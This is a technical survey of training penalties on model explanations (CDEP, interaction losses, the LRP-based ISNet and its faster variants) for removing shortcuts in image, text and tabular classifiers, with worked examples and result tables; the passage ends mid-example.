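On DecoyMNIST, where the shade of a corner patch reveals the digit, CDEP works about as well as RRR and expected gradients, an attribution method that averages gradients along paths between the input and other examples. Rieger and colleagues trained a small convolutional network thirty times with each method. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of test accuracy in percent.

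| Training | DecoyMNIST | ColorMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |
| CDEP | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 31.0 ± 2.3 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Expected gradients | 97.8 ± 0.2 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |

RRR has the highest average accuracy on DecoyMNIST, so replacing the gradient with a CD score did not improve accuracy there. All three penalties can target the patch directly.

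ColorMNIST removes that advantage. Rieger and colleagues gave each digit class its own color in the training set and inverted the colors in the test set. Color and shape occupy the same pixels, so no mask can cover one without the other. An unpenalized network gets 0.2% test accuracy, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the inverted colors lead it to the wrong class.

To apply CDEP without a mask for the color, Rieger and colleagues penalized the contributions of individual pixels. A single pixel has a color but no shape, so if no pixel matters by itself, the network should have to rely on groups of pixels. Penalizing every pixel in every image would have taken too long, so they sampled pixels for each batch, favoring positions where digits usually have ink.

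CDEP was the only method to beat guessing. The paper's supplement shows that expected gradients reached 10.0% only when the penalty was strong enough to make the network give the same answer for every image, so that score is not a partial success. Rieger and colleagues also tried a variant, recommended by the developers of expected gradients, that penalizes differences between the attributions of the three color channels, but it did no better.

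Still, 31% is far from a solution. The same architecture reached 97% to 99% on DecoyMNIST with a penalty, so it could recognize digits by shape. Rieger and colleagues call ColorMNIST a toy problem and note that converting the images to a single channel would solve it. They used it to measure how much a penalty alone could change what the network learns.

### Planted words in movie reviews

For text, Rieger and colleagues planted shortcuts in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and trained an LSTM to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They made three versions of the training set:

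- In the first, they inserted the word "text" somewhere in every positive review and "video" in every negative one.
- In the second, they swapped articles so that "a" appeared only in positive reviews and "the" only in negative ones. This affected 27% of the reviews.
- In the third, "she" appeared only in positive reviews and "he" only in negative ones, which affected about 2%.

They penalized the CD scores of the planted words and tested on reviews without the bias. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 75.4% when the planted words were "text" and "video", from 57.8% to 68.2% when they were the articles, and from 64.2% to 78.0% when they were the pronouns. The pronoun result covers only the test reviews that contain a pronoun, and accuracy on the others did not change.

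The gains are much larger than the variation between runs, and the pronoun result shows that the penalty can work on a shortcut present in very few examples. But Rieger and colleagues report no results for other penalties on these datasets or for an LSTM trained on the original reviews, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the planted words. The shortcut in each version is also a known word that a short program could find and delete. Each penalized group is a single word, so the experiment tests the penalty on features but not on interactions.

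### Raising the importance of race in COMPAS

Rieger and colleagues used CDEP in the opposite direction on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in the United States. The network uses attributes such as age, sex, previous offenses and type of charge to predict whether a person will commit another crime within two years. They restricted the data to Black and white defendants and measured the false positive rate, which they call the wrongful conviction rate. This is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the network recommended for incarceration.

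An ordinary network had a rate of 0.47 for Black defendants and 0.22 for white defendants. Removing race from the input had little effect on these rates, because other attributes, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Rieger and colleagues therefore set the targets so that the network would give race and its interactions more importance and learn how the meaning of the other attributes depends on race.

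| Training | Accuracy (%) | Rate, Black defendants | Rate, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 67.8 ± 1.0 | 0.47 ± 0.03 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Race removed | 68.5 ± 0.3 | 0.44 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.01 |
| CDEP, race raised | 68.8 ± 0.3 | 0.39 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |

Both false positive rates fell without any loss of accuracy, and the gap between them narrowed from 0.25 to 0.19. The relative improvement was slight. Black defendants who did not reoffend were 2.1 times as likely as white ones to be false positives before the change and almost twice as likely after it, about the same ratio as with race removed. The test set held only around 500 people, and the averages cover five runs.

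This experiment's rationale depends on interactions more than any other's, since race was supposed to change how the network uses age or previous offenses. But Rieger and colleagues report only accuracy and error rates. They do not show that the interactions grew, or that this growth lowered the error rates.

### The TensorFlow reimplementation

A team of three reimplemented CDEP for the 2021 ML Reproducibility Challenge. Their repository, *Deep Explanation Penalization (CDEP)*, has training instructions for skin lesions, the three sentiment datasets and DecoyMNIST, but not for ColorMNIST or COMPAS, the two experiments most relevant to the claim about interactions.

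DagsHub's *Wrapping up the Papers with Code ML Reproducibility Challenge*, an account by the platform that hosts the code, explains that the team moved CDEP from PyTorch to TensorFlow. They had to write their own version of PyTorch's "unpool" function, which returns pooled values to their original positions, and later contributed it to a TensorFlow library. Neither the repository's instructions nor DagsHub's account gives any accuracies. The project shows that others could implement the method in another framework, but it doesn't confirm the original results.

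### Does CDEP penalize interactions?

The CDEP loss contains group scores but no interaction score $I(A,B)$. Rearranging the definition of the interaction shows what the score of a combined group includes:

$$\beta(A\cup B)=\beta(A)+\beta(B)+I(A,B).$$

A penalty on the joint score pushes down the sum of all three terms, so it can't constrain only the interaction or only the separate contributions. Rieger and colleagues could have penalized $I(A,B)$ directly, since every term in it is differentiable, but this would have required three decompositions for each pair. They name interaction penalties as future work.

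ColorMNIST takes an indirect route by suppressing $\beta(A)$ for single pixels and hoping that the network will replace them with shape. Nothing in the penalty requires this. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts of red in two neighboring pixels, and suppose the network computes

$$s=r_1+r_2-\mathrm{ReLU}(r_1-r_2)-\mathrm{ReLU}(r_2-r_1)=2\min(r_1,r_2).$$

If only one of the pixels is present, $s$ is zero, so each pixel has a CD score of zero and the penalty is satisfied. If both pixels are fully red, $s$ is 2. The unit thus detects red ink from pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, and it carries no information about the digit's shape except that two neighboring pixels belong to it. It is unknown whether the trained networks did this, but because they could have, a penalty on isolated pixels cannot guarantee a classifier based on shape.

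### Penalties on the interaction itself

Later methods, and one published shortly after CDEP, put an interaction score directly into the loss. Most of them can be written with a single formula. Let $s(C)$ be the network's output when only the features in $C$ are present. The interaction of $A$ and $B$ in the context $C$ is

$$\Delta(A,B;C)=s(C\cup A\cup B)-s(C\cup A)-s(C\cup B)+s(C).$$

This compares the effect of adding $A$ when $B$ is present with its effect when $B$ is absent. In a ReLU network without biases or max-pooling, the CD interaction is the special case in which $C$ is empty. The methods differ mainly in the context they choose and in whether a person decides which interactions to penalize.

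Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, come closest to what CDEP was meant to do. They trained hate speech classifiers on one source of text and wanted to use them on another. Annotators looked at heat maps of the classifier's predictions and wrote down what was wrong. For example, a classifier might react to the word "Sweden" when its prediction should depend on how "to be a failure" modifies "Sweden". A parser turned these comments into rules, which a matching program applied to similar unlabeled sentences. In one experiment, 34 comments covered 370 sentences.

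The loss contains separate terms for attributions and interactions. Each term is the squared distance between a score and its target, which is 0 if the annotator wanted a lower score and 1 if they wanted a higher one. The interaction of two phrases is the importance of one phrase minus its importance with the other masked. When a phrase's importance is the change in output from deleting it, the interaction equals $\Delta$ with the rest of the sentence as context.

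Yao and colleagues then tested the two terms separately on BERT. They report F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale up to 100, and a bias measure (lower is better), which adds up how far the false positive rate for sentences naming particular social groups differs from the overall rate. They started with a classifier trained on Stormfront in one experiment and on HatEval in the other, and tested both on posts from the social network Gab.

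| Penalty | F1, from Stormfront | Bias | F1, from HatEval | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original classifier) | 42.1 ± 1.5 | 16.0 | 29.5 ± 2.5 | 115.6 |
| Attributions only | 44.6 ± 1.6 | 7.2 | 36.8 ± 4.7 | 39.8 |
| Interactions only | 43.2 ± 0.1 | 8.5 | 31.8 ± 0.5 | 170.7 |
| Both | 45.7 ± 1.4 | 12.6 | 39.9 ± 4.4 | 56.2 |

The attribution term accounts for most of the improvement. Adding the interaction term raises F1 by a further 1.1 and 3.1 points in the two experiments, which is within the variation between runs, and increases bias in both. With the classifier from HatEval, the interaction term alone leaves more bias than no penalty. Yao and colleagues conclude that both terms help, but their results support this more for F1 than for bias.

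The small effect may have two causes. An attribution based on deleting a phrase already includes that phrase's interactions with the rest of the sentence, so a separate interaction term has less to correct. Annotators also gave few targets. Of the 370 matched sentences, 291 had a target for only one phrase or one pair of phrases. Together, the penalties raised the time for a training iteration from 30 to 50 seconds.

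Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, penalizes every interaction of a feature, with no input from a user. Take two training examples $x$ and $\tilde x$, and exchange the value of feature $i$ between them to obtain $x^{(i)}$ and $\tilde x^{(i)}$. The loss adds the square of

$$Q_i=f(x)-f(x^{(i)})-f(\tilde x^{(i)})+f(\tilde x).$$

This is the same four-part difference, except that values from another example replace the missing features. It avoids the zero baseline that makes CD scores depend on how the user scales the input. If $Q_i$ is zero for every feature and every pair of possible inputs, the network must be a sum of functions that each depend on one feature. Computing $Q_i$ takes four forward passes and no double backpropagation. A penalty on mixed second derivatives would be useless for a ReLU network, where those derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

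On a dataset of California house prices with eight features, a weak penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error only from 0.370 to 0.378. Removing nearly all of the interaction raised the error to 0.470. On a small wine dataset, a moderate penalty lowered the error from 0.480 to 0.454. Large interactions were not necessarily hard to remove. In one run on the house prices, the penalty cut the interactions of latitude and longitude more than a thousandfold, but cut those of average occupancy, which were the smallest at the start, only sixfold.

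Di Cecco did not test shortcuts, but the result suggests that a network may need few of the interactions it learns. It also suggests addressing the suppression problem by penalizing a shortcut's interactions as well as its separate score. Without interactions, a shortcut can only add a fixed function of its own value to the output, and the penalty on its separate score can then remove that function. Together, the two penalties would cover the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which CDEP misses.

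Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, apply a penalty to hidden units instead of input features. They regard strong interactions as a sign of overfitting. When they gave 5% of the training images random wrong labels and trained networks until the networks fit those labels, interactions were stronger on the mislabeled images than on the others. Averaging $\Delta$ over all contexts for every pair of units takes too much computation, so they sample two sets that each contain 5% of a layer's units, sample a context, and penalize $\Delta^2$.

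They trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the best penalty weight they tried, the accuracy of an AlexNet, an early image network, rose from 66.2% to 70.0%. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches units off at random, reached 67.5%. At the largest penalty weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%. The method uses no mask, so it can't distinguish an interaction that represents a shortcut from one that represents an object.

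*How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026) offers an automatic criterion for choosing which interactions to penalize. It trains two networks together from different random starting points and penalizes the interactions that don't transfer from one to the other, on the theory that these won't generalize. On a reduced version of ImageNet, networks trained this way kept their accuracy after a larger share of their weights was removed. The criterion suits accidental patterns better than shortcuts. Two networks trained on the same colored digits will both learn the colors, so the penalty won't apply to a shortcut that transfers between them.

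In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) more directly pursue the aim of ColorMNIST, which was to make a network rely on larger structures. They sort the interactions between two image patches by order, the number of other patches present in the context. Their suppressing loss isolates the part of the output that comes from a chosen range of orders and trains the network so that predictions from that part are as uncertain as possible.

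Suppressing the lower half of the orders shifted image classifiers toward overall structure. Deng and colleagues hid parts of each image, either at random or only around the edges so that the object's outline stayed visible. Networks with suppressed low orders did much better when the outline stayed visible than with random hiding, while networks with suppressed high orders showed little difference or did better with random hiding.

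In tests on tabular data, the networks with suppressed low-order interactions fit the training examples almost perfectly but had a large gap between training and validation accuracy. They were also easier to fool with small, deliberately chosen changes to the input. Final test accuracy was similar for all the networks. Deng and colleagues did not plant a shortcut in the data, so their loss has not been tested on a task like ColorMNIST, where the network would have to ignore color in single pixels, pairs and larger groups.

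## Layer-wise relevance propagation and the penalty on background relevance

Contextual decomposition scores one group of features at a time, so a full map of an image takes many passes. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scores every pixel in a single pass from the output back to the input. The values in the resulting heatmap, called relevance, are positive for pixels that raised a chosen logit and negative for pixels that lowered it. To train the ISNet, Bassi and colleagues penalize any relevance on the background.

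### From a logit back to the pixels

LRP starts after an ordinary forward pass. Unit $k$ of a layer has computed $z_k=\sum_j w_{jk}a_j+b_k$ from the activations $a_j$ below it and passed on $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)$. The user chooses one logit, sets its relevance to its own value and sets the relevance of all other logits to zero. The basic rule, LRP-0, then divides the relevance $R_k$ of each unit among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to $z_k$:

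$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k}R_k.$$

Repeating this step layer by layer gives each pixel a relevance score. In a network without biases, the fractions for each unit add up to 1, so every layer has the same total relevance and the pixel scores add up to the logit. This property is called conservation. The share of $z_k$ that comes from a bias is not passed to any input, so most real networks conserve relevance only approximately, and Bassi and colleagues call the rules semi-conservative.

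LRP-ε adds a small positive constant to the size of the denominator. This prevents division by zero and absorbs a little relevance at each unit:

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{w_{jk}a_j}{z_k+\mathrm{sign}(z_k)\,\varepsilon}R_k.$$

LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions. With $(\cdot)^+$ for the larger of a value and zero, and $i$ running over all the unit's inputs and its bias, the rule is

$$R_j=\sum_k\frac{(w_{jk}a_j)^+}{\sum_i (w_{ik}a_i)^+}R_k.$$

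It also starts from the sum of the positive contributions to the logit instead of the logit itself.

The $z^B$ rule applies only to the first layer, where the inputs are pixels with a lowest possible value $l$ and a highest possible value $h$. It replaces each contribution $w_{jk}x_j$, in both the numerator and the sum below it, with

$$w_{jk}x_j-l\,w_{jk}^+-h\,w_{jk}^-,$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a pixel with a negative weight gets credit for being dark, in the amount $|w_{jk}|(1-x_j)$. Black pixels can therefore receive relevance. Under the other rules they never can, because their contribution is always zero.

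A small network shows how much the choice of rule matters. Let $x_1$ be a pixel on the object and $x_2$ a pixel on a background mark, both equal to 1, and let

$$u_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2)=3,\qquad u_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+3x_2)=2,\qquad s=2u_1-u_2=4.$$

Under LRP-0, the hidden units' relevances are their contributions to the logit $s$, which are 6 and −2. The object accounts for $\tfrac{2}{3}$ of $u_1$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ of $u_2$, so it receives $\tfrac{2}{3}(6)-\tfrac{1}{2}(-2)=4+1=5$. The mark accounts for $\tfrac{1}{3}$ of $u_1$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}$ of $u_2$, so it receives $\tfrac{1}{3}(6)+\tfrac{3}{2}(-2)=2-3=-1$.

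| Rule | Object | Mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 | 4.97 | −0.99 | 3.98 |
| LRP-z⁺ | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP-0, with $z^B$ in the first layer | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The rules differ even in the sign they give the mark's influence. LRP-z⁺ drops the path through $u_2$, the one that lowers the logit. With $z^B$ in the first layer, the mark's relevance of 2 through $u_1$ cancels its relevance of −2 through $u_2$. The mark still affects the logit, which would be 4.5 if the mark were at half brightness. A background pixel can therefore have zero relevance and still affect the output.

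### LRP as a modified gradient

LRP-0 is closely related to the gradient. Write $G_j=R_j/a_j$ for the relevance per unit of activation. Since $R_k=G_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)$, the LRP-0 rule becomes

$$G_j=\sum_k w_{jk}\,\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z_k)}{z_k}\,G_k.$$

The fraction is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, which is the derivative of the ReLU. The formula is therefore the same as the one for backpropagating a gradient, and it starts from the same value of 1 at the chosen logit. So at the pixels, $G_j$ is the gradient, and the relevance is the gradient times the input, $x_j\,\partial s/\partial x_j$. In the example, the derivatives are 5 and −1 and both inputs are 1, which gives the first row of the table. The equivalence requires that ReLU is the only nonlinearity and that no $z_k$ is zero.

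LRP-ε changes one factor in this formula. An active unit with activation $a$ passes on $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ of the signal instead of all of it. The ISNet uses ε = 0.01, so a unit with activation 0.01 passes on half the signal and a unit with activation 1 passes on 99%. A unit that is off still passes on nothing, so LRP misses such units, as the gradient does.

Bassi and colleagues justify the change with deep Taylor decomposition, a theory that treats each LRP step as an approximate first-order expansion around a reference point. LRP-0 puts the reference at zero activation. LRP-ε moves it closer to the actual activations, which should reduce the error. But the distance shrinks only by the same factor $a/(a+\varepsilon)$, so for an activation of 1 the reference moves by just 1%. The theoretical advantage is therefore confined to weakly active units.

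The practical advantage of LRP-ε may be larger. Gradients of very deep networks are noisy, and LRP-ε damps the contributions of units that are barely active. It also makes the heatmap change more gradually as training adjusts the weights, because a unit's factor $a/(a+\varepsilon)$ rises continuously from zero when the unit switches on, whereas under LRP-0 the factor jumps from 0 to 1.

A loss on the heatmap still requires double backpropagation. To do this with standard software, Bassi and colleagues write the relevance pass as a second network, the LRP block, whose layers reuse the classifier's weights in reverse order and take in the activations stored during the forward pass. The software can then differentiate the classifier and the block in the usual way, as one long forward computation. After training, the block can be removed, so the classifier runs as fast as an ordinary one.

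### The ISNet loss

The ISNet minimizes

$$L=(1-P)\,L_C+P\,L_{\mathrm{LRP}},$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss, $L_{\mathrm{LRP}}$ the heatmap loss and $P$ its weight. The masks here have a 1 on the object and a 0 on the background. The heatmaps come from LRP-ε in every layer except the first, where $z^B$ gave better accuracy in preliminary tests. Two other rules, LRP-γ and LRP-αβ, produced no resistance to background shortcuts.

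The main part of $L_{\mathrm{LRP}}$ is a background term. For each heatmap, training takes the absolute values, so that positive and negative relevance count equally, and then carries out these steps:

1. Divide the map by its average over the object. A background pixel with a value of 1 is then as important as an average object pixel.
2. Set all object pixels to zero.
3. Sort the remaining values $V_1\ge V_2\ge\dots$ and take the weighted average $r=\sum_i d^iV_i\,/\sum_i d^i$.
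4. Apply the penalty $-\ln\!\big(1-\tfrac{r}{r+E}\big)$. With $E=1$, the value in all the experiments, this simplifies to $\ln(1+r)$.

$d$ determines how much the loss concentrates on small spots. At $d=1$, $r$ is the plain average over the image, so a small mark barely changes it. At $d=0.9$, the setting for X-rays, the 44 strongest background pixels, out of about 50,000 pixels in the image, carry 99% of the weight. For color images, the loss computes $r$ separately for each color channel.

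A network can reduce the gradient penalty (RRR) by shrinking all its gradients, including those on the object. The division in step 1 removes this loophole, but it lets a network lower the ratio by inflating relevance on the object instead. The heatmap loss therefore has a foreground term, which is zero while the total absolute relevance on the object stays within a preset range and grows quadratically outside it. Bassi and colleagues take the range from the heatmaps of an ordinary classifier. The foreground term also rules out a heatmap of all zeros, which would otherwise minimize the background term.

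### Why every class needs its own heatmap

A background mark can determine which class wins without affecting the winning logit. Suppose two classes have the logits $A=2x_1$ and $B=3x_1-2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the object and $x_2$ is the mark. When $x_1=x_2=1$, $A$ is 2 and $B$ is 1, so $A$ wins. Without the mark, $B$ would be 3 and would win. The mark has no relevance in the heatmap for $A$. Its effect appears only in the heatmap for $B$, where its relevance is −2.

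Bassi and colleagues therefore compute and penalize one heatmap per class for each training image. Training gets slower as the number of classes grows, so they used only three of the 120 breeds in their dog dataset. Their later variants use only one or two heatmaps per image.

### Planted shapes

The dog-breed experiment with planted shapes was the smallest of three, with 240 training images. The second used chest X-rays labeled normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. The third used photographs of faces labeled for rosy cheeks, high cheekbones and smiling, and each shape appeared whenever its attribute was present. The dog classifier was a VGG-19, which has 19 layers. The other two classifiers were DenseNet121s, which have 121 layers and many connections that skip layers.

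Bassi and colleagues compared the ISNet with several alternatives, including the gradient penalty. Another alternative kept the ISNet loss but replaced LRP with the gradient times the input, to isolate the effect of ε. A third, GAIN, trains on Grad-CAM heatmaps, which come from the network's last convolutional layer. In a fourth, one network finds the object and erases the background, then a second network classifies what is left.

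The table shows F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the classes. Each cell gives the score with the shapes as in training, then without them, then with misleading shapes.

| Training | Dogs | X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.6 / 41.9 / 7.1 | 77.5 / 43.4 / 19.5 | 97.4 / 64.1 / 39.8 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 85.1 / 54.8 / 29.9 | 46.4 / 45.8 / 42.6 | 79.4 / 77.0 / 55.7 |
| GAIN | 93.5 / 44.5 / 10.0 | 41.0 / 30.6 / 21.9 | 88.6 / 77.3 / 63.3 |
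| ISNet loss on gradient × input | 55.0 / 54.5 / 54.5 | 54.2 / 54.4 / 41.7 | 49.6 / 49.9 / 50.3 |
| Background erased | 51.9 / 51.9 / 51.8 | 61.8 / 61.9 / 61.8 | 79.4 / 79.4 / 79.4 |
| ISNet | 54.8 / 55.3 / 54.8 | 77.5 / 77.5 / 77.5 | 80.7 / 80.7 / 80.7 |

The paper's text gives 54.6 instead of 41.9 for the unpenalized dog classifier without shapes, but 41.9 is closer to the share of images the classifier got right.

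The ISNet's scores barely change when the shapes change. Its low score on dogs is about what 240 images allowed, since a reference network that never saw any shapes scored only 55.6. The ISNet also matched the reference score of 80.2 on faces. On X-rays it far exceeded the reference score of 54.6, because those images contain natural shortcuts as well as the planted ones.

The dog results suggest that much of the gain over RRR comes from the form of the loss. Gradient times input did as well as LRP, within the margin of error, when used with the same loss, while RRR fell to 29.9 on misleading shapes. Bassi and colleagues tried RRR with penalty weights up to $10^{20}$. Stronger penalties lowered the RRR loss but did not necessarily reduce the network's reliance on the shapes, and the three RRR scores became equal only when the network was practically guessing.

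LRP showed its advantage in the deeper network, DenseNet121. The ISNet loss converged without difficulty with LRP-ε, but it did not converge with gradient times input, even after changes to the learning rate and other settings. Gradient times input also failed to converge in a preliminary test with DenseNet121 on the dog images, which suggests that the cause was the network's depth and not the dataset.

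Training a network to locate an object does not ensure that it classifies by that object. Bassi and colleagues also trained a single network to both outline the lungs and make the diagnosis. It outlined the lungs well, but its F1 for diagnosis dropped from 66.7 with the planted shapes to 34.1 without them and 15.6 with misleading ones.

All the networks started from random weights, because pretraining on ImageNet would have made the comparison depend on what the pretrained features suited. In a side experiment, for example, pretraining raised a transformer's F1 from 68.5 to 96.3 on the X-rays with shapes but lowered it from 32.7 to 3.1 when the shapes were misleading, so the network had become better at using the shortcut.

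The experiments also suggest a way to choose the penalty weight, which can't be chosen using ordinary validation data. Bassi and colleagues add an artificial shortcut to the training images, then pick settings that score well on validation images without the shortcut and nearly the same on validation images with it. They left out weight decay because it pushed the network toward heatmaps of zero. On dogs, any $P$ from 0.3 to 0.7 closed the gap between the three tests with similar accuracy, but scores fell when $P$ was about 0.8 or higher.

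The margins of error in these experiments reflect the number of test images and do not measure how much the scores would vary between training runs.

### X-rays from other hospitals

To study natural shortcuts, Bassi and colleagues trained on X-rays from some hospitals and tested on X-rays from others. In the COVID-19 training data, all the positive images came from one hospital in Brescia, Italy, and the normal and pneumonia images came from Stanford. For tuberculosis, the positive images came from an international collection, mostly from Eastern Europe and the Caucasus, and the normal images again came from Stanford. A segmentation network generated the lung masks. The penalty settings came from the planted-shape experiment on COVID-19 images, so the external test images were not used to choose them.

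The table gives F1 and the ROC AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Training | COVID-19, F1 | AUC | Tuberculosis, F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 54.6 | 0.81 | 56.6 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 55.0 | 0.78 | 66.3 | 0.73 |
| GAIN | 46.6 | 0.72 | 59.9 | 0.68 |
| Background erased | 64.5 | 0.83 | 57.6 | 0.67 |
| ISNet | 77.3 | 0.95 | 73.8 | 0.81 |

Most of the ISNet's gain on COVID-19 came from fewer false positives. The unpenalized network labeled 751 of the 1,665 test images without COVID-19 as COVID-19, and the ISNet labeled 7 as COVID-19. The ISNet also recognized 1,210 of 1,295 pneumonia images, compared with 381 for the unpenalized network. But it missed 249 of 1,515 COVID-19 cases, compared with 125, and was no better at recognizing normal lungs, identifying 210 of 370 correctly, compared with 211.

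In the COVID-19 test, the classes still differed by source. The positive images came from hospitals in Spain, the pneumonia images from a center in Maryland, and the normal images from Maryland and Shenzhen. The mask also does nothing about traces of a hospital within the lungs, such as image contrast. The test therefore shows that the ISNet transfers to new hospitals better than the other models, but not that its score comes only from signs of disease.

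The tuberculosis test is cleaner because its positive and normal images both came from the same two places, Montgomery County in Maryland and Shenzhen. The unpenalized network's AUC fell from 0.999 on held-out images from the training sources to 0.58 on the external images. The ISNet's F1 also fell, from 97.4 to 73.8. Its lead over RRR exceeds the margins of error in AUC but not in F1.

The penalty outperformed a pipeline that erases the background entirely, which Bassi and colleagues attribute to the outline that erasing leaves behind. Heatmaps of the pipeline's second network showed relevance along the edges of the lungs and in the blank area around them, so the network may have learned the cutout's shape and position as a new shortcut. The pipeline was also sensitive to the cutoff for counting a pixel as lung. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5 would have increased the pipeline's tuberculosis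 score from 57.6 to 63.1, but nothing in the training data indicated that the change would help.

A classifier trained on images with the background erased also needs it erased at test time. When Bassi and colleagues gave the COVID-19 pipeline's classifier whole X-rays, its F1 fell from 64.5 to 21.7. The ISNet, by contrast, needs no masks after training.

The penalty brings little benefit where the background is harmless, and it can lower performance. On faces without planted shapes, the ISNet scored 79.5 and an ordinary network 80.2. In another experiment, Bassi and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from Stanford alone to recognize lung conditions, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital in Boston. The ISNet's average AUC was 0.69 and the ordinary network's was 0.72, but the difference was within the margins of error. The gap was clearer on validation images from Stanford, where the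 ISNet scored 0.74 and the ordinary network 0.80.

Errors in the masks may account for some of the drop in performance. The network that generated the masks sometimes failed to recognize very opaque areas as lung, and the ISNet tended to avoid them, even though opacity can be a sign of disease. A radiologist marked the lesions in 30 X-rays that ISNets had classified correctly, ten for each disease. The strongest relevance fell inside a marked lesion in eight of the COVID-19 images, six of the tuberculosis images and four of the pneumonia images. Only one image had substantial relevance outside the lungs, near the armpit, which some training masks had wrongly included.

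### When the heatmap improves and the reliance stays

GAIN's failure raises a problem for every explanation penalty. GAIN's Grad-CAM heatmaps showed no relevance on the planted shapes, yet its F1 on dogs fell from 93.5 to 10.0 when the shapes became misleading. LRP heatmaps of the same networks did highlight the shapes.

Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one, and weights each by the average gradient of the logit with respect to that map. It sums the weighted maps, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This assumes that an activation in the middle of a feature map comes from the middle of the image. But in a deep network each late activation can depend on almost the whole image, so training can route information about a corner mark into activations that line up with the object. Grad-CAM then highlights the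 object, and the penalty stays low. Bassi and colleagues call this spurious mapping.

Setting negative values to zero also hides any mark that works by lowering a logit. Bassi and colleagues tested whether this was the main cause by using absolute values instead and penalizing the heatmaps of all classes. GAIN still relied on the background, which supports their view that the position mismatch is the deeper problem. A second Grad-CAM method, hierarchical attention mining, failed similarly on the Stanford X-rays with planted shapes. Its AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.63 when the shapes were removed, while the ISNet stayed at 0.70.

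LRP should resist spurious mapping because it continues back past the last convolutional layer. If a corner mark caused an activation in the middle of a feature map, the relevance of that activation flows back to the corner, where the penalty can act on it. This argument is sound about positions, but the experiments are less conclusive about Grad-CAM because neither GAIN nor hierarchical attention mining used the ISNet loss. GAIN includes a term that encourages the network to use more of the image, and hierarchical attention mining had lesion masks for fewer than 2% of its training images. A Grad-CAM penalty with the ISNet loss would have been a closer comparison.

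LRP heatmaps can mislead in other ways. Bassi and colleagues first tried a simpler loss, the ratio of relevance on the background to relevance on the object. Training with this loss produced a fine chessboard pattern of strong positive and negative relevance across the object. The pattern didn't help tell the classes apart, but its large absolute values made the ratio small while the network kept using the background. The foreground term in the final loss prevents this. Bassi and colleagues also stop the heatmap loss from adjusting the biases directly, because larger biases would absorb relevance before it reached the pixels.

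In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned image classifiers to radically change their heatmaps, including those from LRP, without losing accuracy.

In principle, the ε rule leaves at least one such route open. Suppose a hidden unit responds to a background mark with an activation of 1. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by 10,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10,000 leaves the network's predictions unchanged for every image. But the unit now passes on 1% of its relevance instead of 99%, so the mark almost vanishes from the heatmap. The foreground term does not prevent this, since the relevance on the object can stay the same. Weight decay would discourage such large weights, but the ISNet is trained without it.

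The ISNets in the planted-shape experiments evidently did not do this, because their scores stayed the same when the shapes were removed or indicated the wrong class.

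## Relevance penalties for many classes and for vision transformers

The ISNet penalizes one heatmap per class for every training image, because a background mark can change which class is predicted by lowering another class's logit. This was practical with three dog breeds, but Bassi and colleagues estimate that training with all 120 breeds in the dataset would take about two months. The heatmaps also use so much memory that, with about ten classes, a ten-gigabyte graphics card has to process images one at a time. *Faster ISNet* presents three variants that need only one or two heatmaps per image, however many classes there are.

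### One or two heatmaps for all the classes

The Dual ISNet sets the relevance of each logit to the logit's own value and propagates them all back together under LRP-ε, which produces a single heatmap. Apart from the effect of ε, this heatmap is the input times the gradient of the sum of the logits. But a classifier's decision depends on the differences between logits, and a mark can change these differences without changing the sum.

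Suppose two classes have the logits $A=x_1+2x_2$ and $B=3x_1-2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the object and $x_2$ is the mark. When both inputs equal 1, $A=3$ and $B=1$, so the model predicts the first class. Removing the mark ($x_2=0$) gives $A=1$ and $B=3$, which changes the prediction to the second class. The mark's relevance is 2 in the heatmap for $A$ and −2 in the heatmap for $B$, so it is zero in the joint heatmap.

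Bassi and colleagues therefore add a second joint heatmap, computed with LRP-z⁺. This rule passes back only positive contributions, so contributions cannot cancel, and the mark receives its 2 from $A$. Once training removes that contribution, only the −2 from $B$ is left, and it shows up in the LRP-ε heatmap. The LRP-z⁺ heatmap alone would not be enough because it omits the mark's negative effect on $B$.

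In principle, a deeper network can still hide a mark from both heatmaps. Let

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1-2x_2),\qquad v=\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1),\qquad A=v-u,\qquad B=u.$$

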